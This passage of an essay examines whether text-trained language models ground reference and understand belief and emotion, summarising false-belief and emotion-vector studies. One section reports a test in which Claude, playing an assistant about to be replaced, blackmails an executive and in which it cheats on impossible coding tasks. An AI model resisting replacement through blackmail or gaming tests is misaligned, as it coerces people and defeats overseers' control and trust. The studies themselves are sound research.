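The usual reply is that real structures are much less regular than this circle. For example, a strong yellow is much lighter than a strong blue. If we add lightness to the example and only yellow stands out, the yellow state can match only yellow, which leaves two ways to match the whole circle. If blue also stands out because it is especially dark, only one way remains. Language has a great many such irregularities. Most things people call red are not vegetables, "green" goes with grass and envy, and "ski" occurs much more with some months than with others. With enough irregularities, there may be only one way to match the whole structure.

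Some experiments support this reply. Ramidi and Scharp describe one by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match word vectors with image vectors without being told which words went with which pictures. Ten words can be paired with ten kinds of picture in 3,628,800 ways. The researchers checked them all to find the pairing that best preserved the distances between vectors, and in the best cases that pairing was completely correct. In a harder test, their program sorted pictures into ten kinds without any labelled examples and was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

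A few known pairs also help when there are many concepts. Ramidi and Scharp also report a simulation of how children learn words, in which a program had to match two new words to two new images by comparing them with the words and images it had already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83.

These results show that two structures can be asymmetrical enough for researchers to match them. But people had already ensured that both sides covered the same kinds of thing. A model with words for everything from haddock to bankruptcy would be much harder to match, since no set of pictures covers exactly the same things. Each of these experiments also needed images, which a text-only system doesn't have. If someone added a camera, the structure the system has learned might make it easy to teach it to recognise things, but it can't recognise any of them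 yet.

### What makes a match count as reference

Even a perfect and unique match would not explain why the states refer to the things they match. A street plan of one town may fit another town perfectly, but it is still a plan of the town the surveyor measured. As with Twin Earth, something other than structure must determine which of the two is represented, and the obvious candidate is causal history.

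Ramidi and Scharp argue that the match between a model's vectors and the world has a cause. People see mountains and trails together, so they write about them together, and the words end up near each other in the model's vectors. In their view, a model's words have meaning because they have the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way by patterns in people's experience. They hope this could solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem, but they offer only a sketch and do not say in detail what the right way is.

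They also use it against Bender and Koller's octopus argument. If the octopus had a camera, it could look for the transformation that best fits its pictures to the islanders' words, and so find out what "coconut" stands for before seeing one. That is plausible, given how well such matching sometimes works, but Bender and Koller's argument was about an octopus with access only to text.

If causes connect words with things, it isn't clear how much structure contributes to reference. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, the imaginary land where it is set. A probe might therefore recover a good map of Middle-earth from a language model. The vectors would match Tolkien's map, but "Mordor" would still not refer to any real place. Luke's "Peano" was the opposite case, since it had a reference but hardly any structure.

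A rich structure contributes to inferential grasp. Someone whose ideas about cities are arranged like a map can work out that a flight from Oslo to Cairo goes roughly south, even if nobody has told them. Crediting a model with this ability requires evidence that it uses its map to make such inferences, including ones that no writer has already made. Interventions and unfamiliar questions can provide better evidence of this than a high R².

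A structural match also doesn't establish what would make the map wrong. Rome is further north than New York, which surprises many people. If a text-only model put Rome to the south, we could say that it had misplaced the city or that it had accurately represented what many writers assume. Researchers using a probe trained on true latitudes would count the result as an error, but only because they chose true latitudes as the standard. Whether the model itself has made an error depends on whether its internal state has the function of representing Rome, which Coelho Mollo and Millière found hard to establish for next-token training.

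## Tests of whether models understand belief, desire and emotion

Someone who thinks Rome is further south than New York has a false belief and may lose a bet because of it. Researchers can't easily settle whether a language model's own map can be mistaken in this way, but they can test whether the model predicts how that person will bet. Most such tests adapt the false-belief task, a story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that it has been moved. The task suits text-only systems because researchers can present it entirely in words.

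### Sean's book

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, asked whether exposure to language could explain how people succeed on false-belief tasks. They wrote 12 short scenarios, each in 16 versions. In one, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. In half the versions Sean watches her, and in the other half he is in the kitchen. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right word is "basket" if he watched and "box" if he didn't. Each passage mentioned both places twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so always picking the place mentioned last would not work.

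The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, though not by reinforcement learning from human ratings. It is therefore close to a text-only system, but it is not a base model. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two places:

log-odds = ln P(box) − ln P(basket)

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10 when Sean was away. The log-odds of "box" over "basket" are ln 3, or 1.10. When Sean watched, the model gives them 0.20 and 0.15, and the log-odds fall to 0.29. This change is in the right direction, so the model is sensitive to what Sean saw. But it prefers "box" both times, so it is right only half the time.

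GPT-3's log-odds also moved in the right direction, and it gave the right place the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages. People read one passage each and were right 82.7% of the time. What the character had seen also affected people's answers in a way that GPT-3's probabilities didn't predict. Trott and his co-authors concluded that learning from language may explain part of the human ability but not all of it. GPT-3 was also trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

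The human score depends on which participants are counted. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613, mostly excluding those who failed check questions about where the object was at the start and the end. With everyone included, people scored 55.8%. When only those whose answers named neither place were excluded, the score was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions seem fair, because the researchers planned them in advance and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests inattention. But even with these exclusions, the human lead is not very large.

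The researchers also had several versions of GPT-3 supply the next word freely. Text-davinci-002 was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the largest base model. One might conclude from this that most of the ability came from later training.

### Forty-one open models

A larger study makes that conclusion doubtful. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 models that anyone can download, some of them base models and others further trained on instructions. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen, and the average accuracy was 56.4%. The best score was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. The top models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, including the base model. Across the sample, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 percentage points higher, but instruction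 training made no reliable difference.

So a system trained only to predict text can get about three-quarters of these passages right. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on both a model's size and how much text it has processed. The evidence comes from copies of OLMo 2 and an older family, Pythia, saved at different stages of next-token training. We would expect this pattern if models learn about belief from text, but it doesn't show exactly what they learn.

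The study of 41 models also found that people chose the object's original place more often after "thinks the book is in the" than after "goes to get the book from the", and that the models did too, on average. In English, saying that someone thinks something often hints that he is wrong, as in "Tom thinks he locked the door". This hint influenced people about as much as it influenced a model in the middle of the sample, but what the character had seen influenced people more than it influenced any of the models. Models seem to learn the hint in "thinks" very well from text, perhaps because it is a matter of usage, but they seem to learn to keep track of who saw what less well.

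Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because too little is known about how companies train them, and they accept that those models might do better. Their result shows what 41 fairly small models learned from language statistics, but it doesn't set a limit on what a model could learn from text.

### The transparent bag

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models. GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman replied that year by slightly altering the tasks. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original test, but in many altered versions it still attributed the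 false belief to the character. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on some tests of theory of mind. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was a text-only system.

Ullman's examples have been online for years, so later models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which are also not text-only systems in the strict sense. Their developers had trained them to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, by rewarding correct results. A full mark required a correct answer with correct reasoning. Averaged over the questions, the scores were:

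| Model | Five kinds of alteration (10 questions) | The other two kinds (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Reasoning helped Claude with stories such as one in which Jake puts children's toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it replied that Jake had only just put the toys in, and changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find solutions more reliably but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. Claude's answers about Jake support this view, because asking it why was enough to make it correct its mistake.

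In one story that the models nearly always got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and leaves, and then Adu comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and said that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, apparently because the flower is in plain view when Adu walks in. They suggest that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

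That may be so, but a model could also learn from text that you can see what is on top of a suitcase. Claude's own description suggests another explanation, that the model gave the answer to a famous test because the story resembled it so closely. It would also help to know how people answer, since some might think that Adu would turn to the chest out of habit before noticing the flower. With only four questions of these two kinds, the safest conclusion is that the models of 2025 could handle most alterations of the sort that GPT-3.5 failed on, but still failed on some.

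### Mary at the checkout

The usual false-belief question asks either what a character thinks or where he will look. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether models can say what someone knows and whether they can use this to predict what that person will do. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a tin of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "notice" and "believe", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see the mould through the tin.

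Guessing would give 50% on each question. These are some of the scores:

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Qwen 2.5 is the only model in this table that is close to text-only, and its developers had also trained it further. A revised version of the study includes GPT-5, which, like the other leading models, scored above 95% on what the character knows but at least 30% lower on what she will do. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did best at predicting what she will do, with 84.1%.

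A score of 7.6% can't come from guessing, so the models systematically predicted that Mary would act on something she didn't know. Perhaps the mould mattered so much in the story that they answered as though Mary had read the story too, like a three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box. Or perhaps they predicted that Mary would report the mouldy food because companies train chatbots to give responsible advice, and reporting it is the responsible thing to do. Testing base models on the same stories would help to decide between these explanations, because base models have not had that training.

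On either explanation, the models often failed to draw an inference that is part of an ordinary understanding of "she doesn't know". They seemed to have the premise, since they stated it when asked. The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested had a similar gap between what they could rate and what they mentioned unprompted. The success of o1-preview also suggests that a model can have the information and fail to use it.

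Predicting what Mary will do also requires an assumption about what she wants. A food inspector might buy the tin because she knew about the mould. The stories rely on ordinary wishes, such as wanting crisps one can eat, so a model can do well by assuming that everyone wants the usual things. A harder test of desire would give two characters the same beliefs but different aims.

### Finding emotions in a model's states

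Researchers can also look for concepts of emotion inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. The model can process images and has had extensive later training, so it is not a text-only system.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as someone finding her grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. They told the model to make the character feel the emotion without using the word itself or its direct synonyms. It had to convey fear, for instance, through what the character did, said, thought or physically felt.

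The researchers then recorded the model's internal vectors for the stories, starting from the fiftieth token, when the emotion should have become apparent. They averaged the vectors for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions:

fear vector = average for fear stories − average for all emotions

With only three emotions and two numbers per vector, the averages might be (5, 1) for fear, (1, 6) for joy and (3, 2) for grief. The overall average would then be (3, 3), and subtracting it from the fear average would give a fear vector of (2, −2). This subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how far the model's state at any token pointed in the direction of fear.

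The vectors responded to situations as well as to words. In one message, a user says she feels great because she has taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and her pain has gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The difference hardly appeared in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

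The vectors were arranged much as people group emotions, with fear close to anxiety and joy close to excitement. The direction in which the vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are, and the direction in which they varied second most correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, and expect that simple word vectors would show much the same arrangement. If they are right, a system can also learn this arrangement from which words appear near each other.

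A weakness of the method is that the model wrote the stories. If it had a mistaken idea of resignation, its stories about resigned people would contain the mistake, and so would the vector. The researchers read samples of the stories for 30 of the emotions, and the human ratings are an independent check on pleasantness and intensity. Neither check shows whether the model distinguishes "resigned" from "weary" as people do.

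### Desperate and calm

To find out whether the model used these vectors, the researchers added them to its states or subtracted them, which they call steering. In one test, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. They counted how often it resorted to blackmail:

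| Change to the model's states | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

The vectors therefore influence what the model does. Adding a little of the anger vector made blackmail more frequent, but adding a lot made it less frequent, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. Anger makes people throw away an advantage too. On impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one example of this cheating, the text showed no sign of desperation.

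Steering also changed the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Adding "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against an equal rival would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

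These choices are not clearly desires. The base model's preferences were very similar to the finished model's, except that the finished model was less willing to do harmful things. When a base model continues a question addressed to an AI assistant, it may simply be predicting what such a character would say it prefers. That requires some grasp of what preferring is, but it does not obviously require having preferences.

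Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of people with an emotion, together with the internal representations that cause it. They decline to conclude that the model feels anything, noting that it has no heartbeat or hormones and that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and invented characters.

The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. The researchers looked for a lasting mood by training a probe on conversations in which a speaker hid an emotion or talked about something else. The probe did well on similar conversations, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it. A vector for grief can be active for a single token, which is a good reason not to call its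 activity grief if Wittgenstein is right that grief is a pattern in a life. The vector may still help the model write and reason about grieving people.

### A loving tone

The "loving" vector makes a heart symbol and words such as "treasure" more likely. In eight test conversations, it was more active at the start of the model's reply than at the end of the user's message, including those where the user had lost his job or had called the model's last answer useless.

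In another conversation, a user says that his paintings predict the future and that he is afraid to paint disasters. The unmodified model suggested that he was noticing coincidences and proposed that he test his powers by sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. When "loving" was strongly added, the model told him that he might have extraordinary intuition and encouraged him to paint hope and healing, though a loving friend would probably have been more honest.

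The comparison is a little unfair, because exaggerating one direction can turn any attitude into a caricature, and one vector doesn't capture everything a model has learned about love. But the result fits how the researchers found the vector, which was from one-paragraph stories. A story that short can show affection in how somebody speaks, but it can't put love to the test, in Wittgenstein's phrase. Researchers could use longer texts, for instance by giving a model the first half of a novel and asking which of two suitors will still be there at the end.

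The tests of belief and emotion described here do not examine promising or kinship directly, though the three questions about Mary could be adapted. A test could describe a father who promises his daughter a trip to the zoo and then agrees to work that day. It could ask whether she expects to go, what she will say when he cancels, and whether she would be wrong to complain if he had only said that he might take her. Good answers would be evidence that a model understands what a promise commits someone to, but would not show that anyone could rely on a promise from the model.

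### Memory, cues and later training

Remembering the answers may explain a model's perfect score on Sally and Anne, but it is a weaker explanation for success with new or altered stories. It doesn't explain GPT-3's score on the passages about Sean and the others, because the researchers had newly written them. Some of the 41 models may have trained on those passages after publication, but the best of them did no better than GPT-3 had. Familiarity with the test seems to have hurt performance on the story of the flower.

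Another explanation is that the models rely on shallow cues in the wording. GPT-3 was more likely to choose the original place when the passage mentioned it first, even though the order of mention has nothing to do with what Sean believes. The balanced design prevents a model from scoring well by relying on this order, but it can't remove every cue, because a story has to say somehow that Sean was away. A model might have learned only to associate "while he is away" with the original place.

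The philosopher Marta Halina suggested an answer to the same worry about chimpanzees, and Trott and colleagues recommend it for language models. An animal that treats closed eyes, a turned head and a solid barrier all as ways of not seeing is doing more than responding to one cue. By this standard, the variety of the tests matters more than the score on any one of them. The transparent-bag test counted heavily against GPT-3.5, and passing five kinds of alteration out of seven counts in favour of the later models. Studies of a model's internal states can also help. Sofroniew and colleagues mention one in which Zhu and others read beliefs from these states and changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks by altering them.

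Training on instructions or ratings could also explain the models' performance. Such training seems unnecessary for the false-belief passages, given how well the base version of OLMo 2 did. For emotions, Anthropic's researchers compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. The activity of the emotion vectors correlated between the two models at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Later training had mainly made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "exuberant" less active. The researchers infer that the model probably acquired most of its emotion concepts during its initial training. This gives some support to the idea that a system can learn these concepts from text alone, but the evidence would be stronger if the initial training were known to have contained no images.

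Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, raises a problem that rewriting the test stories can't solve. A text-only model can show what it understands only by producing text, so no test can separate its understanding of belief from its skill with words. By contrast, some people who have lost much of their language through brain damage can still show that they understand what others think, and psychologists who test children usually measure the children's language separately.

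This matters a great deal to anyone looking for a kind of thought behind language, but less for inferential grasp, which is itself partly a skill with words. All the belief tests and most of the emotion tests measure inferential grasp. They don't test reference to particular people, since Sean and Mary are fictional. They also don't test participation, because nobody in the stories can thank the model, lie to it or hold it to what it says.

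Recognition is less clear-cut, because a text-only system doesn't always depend on someone else's description. If a woman types that her dog died this morning and she doesn't know what to do with his things, the message itself expresses her grief. A friend who received it on her phone would have only those words and her knowledge of the woman to go on. Within typed conversation, a text-only system could perhaps recognise grief, much as it can encounter real commas. When Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a very similar message, the "sad" vector activated, but they had made the message up, so there was no grief to recognise.
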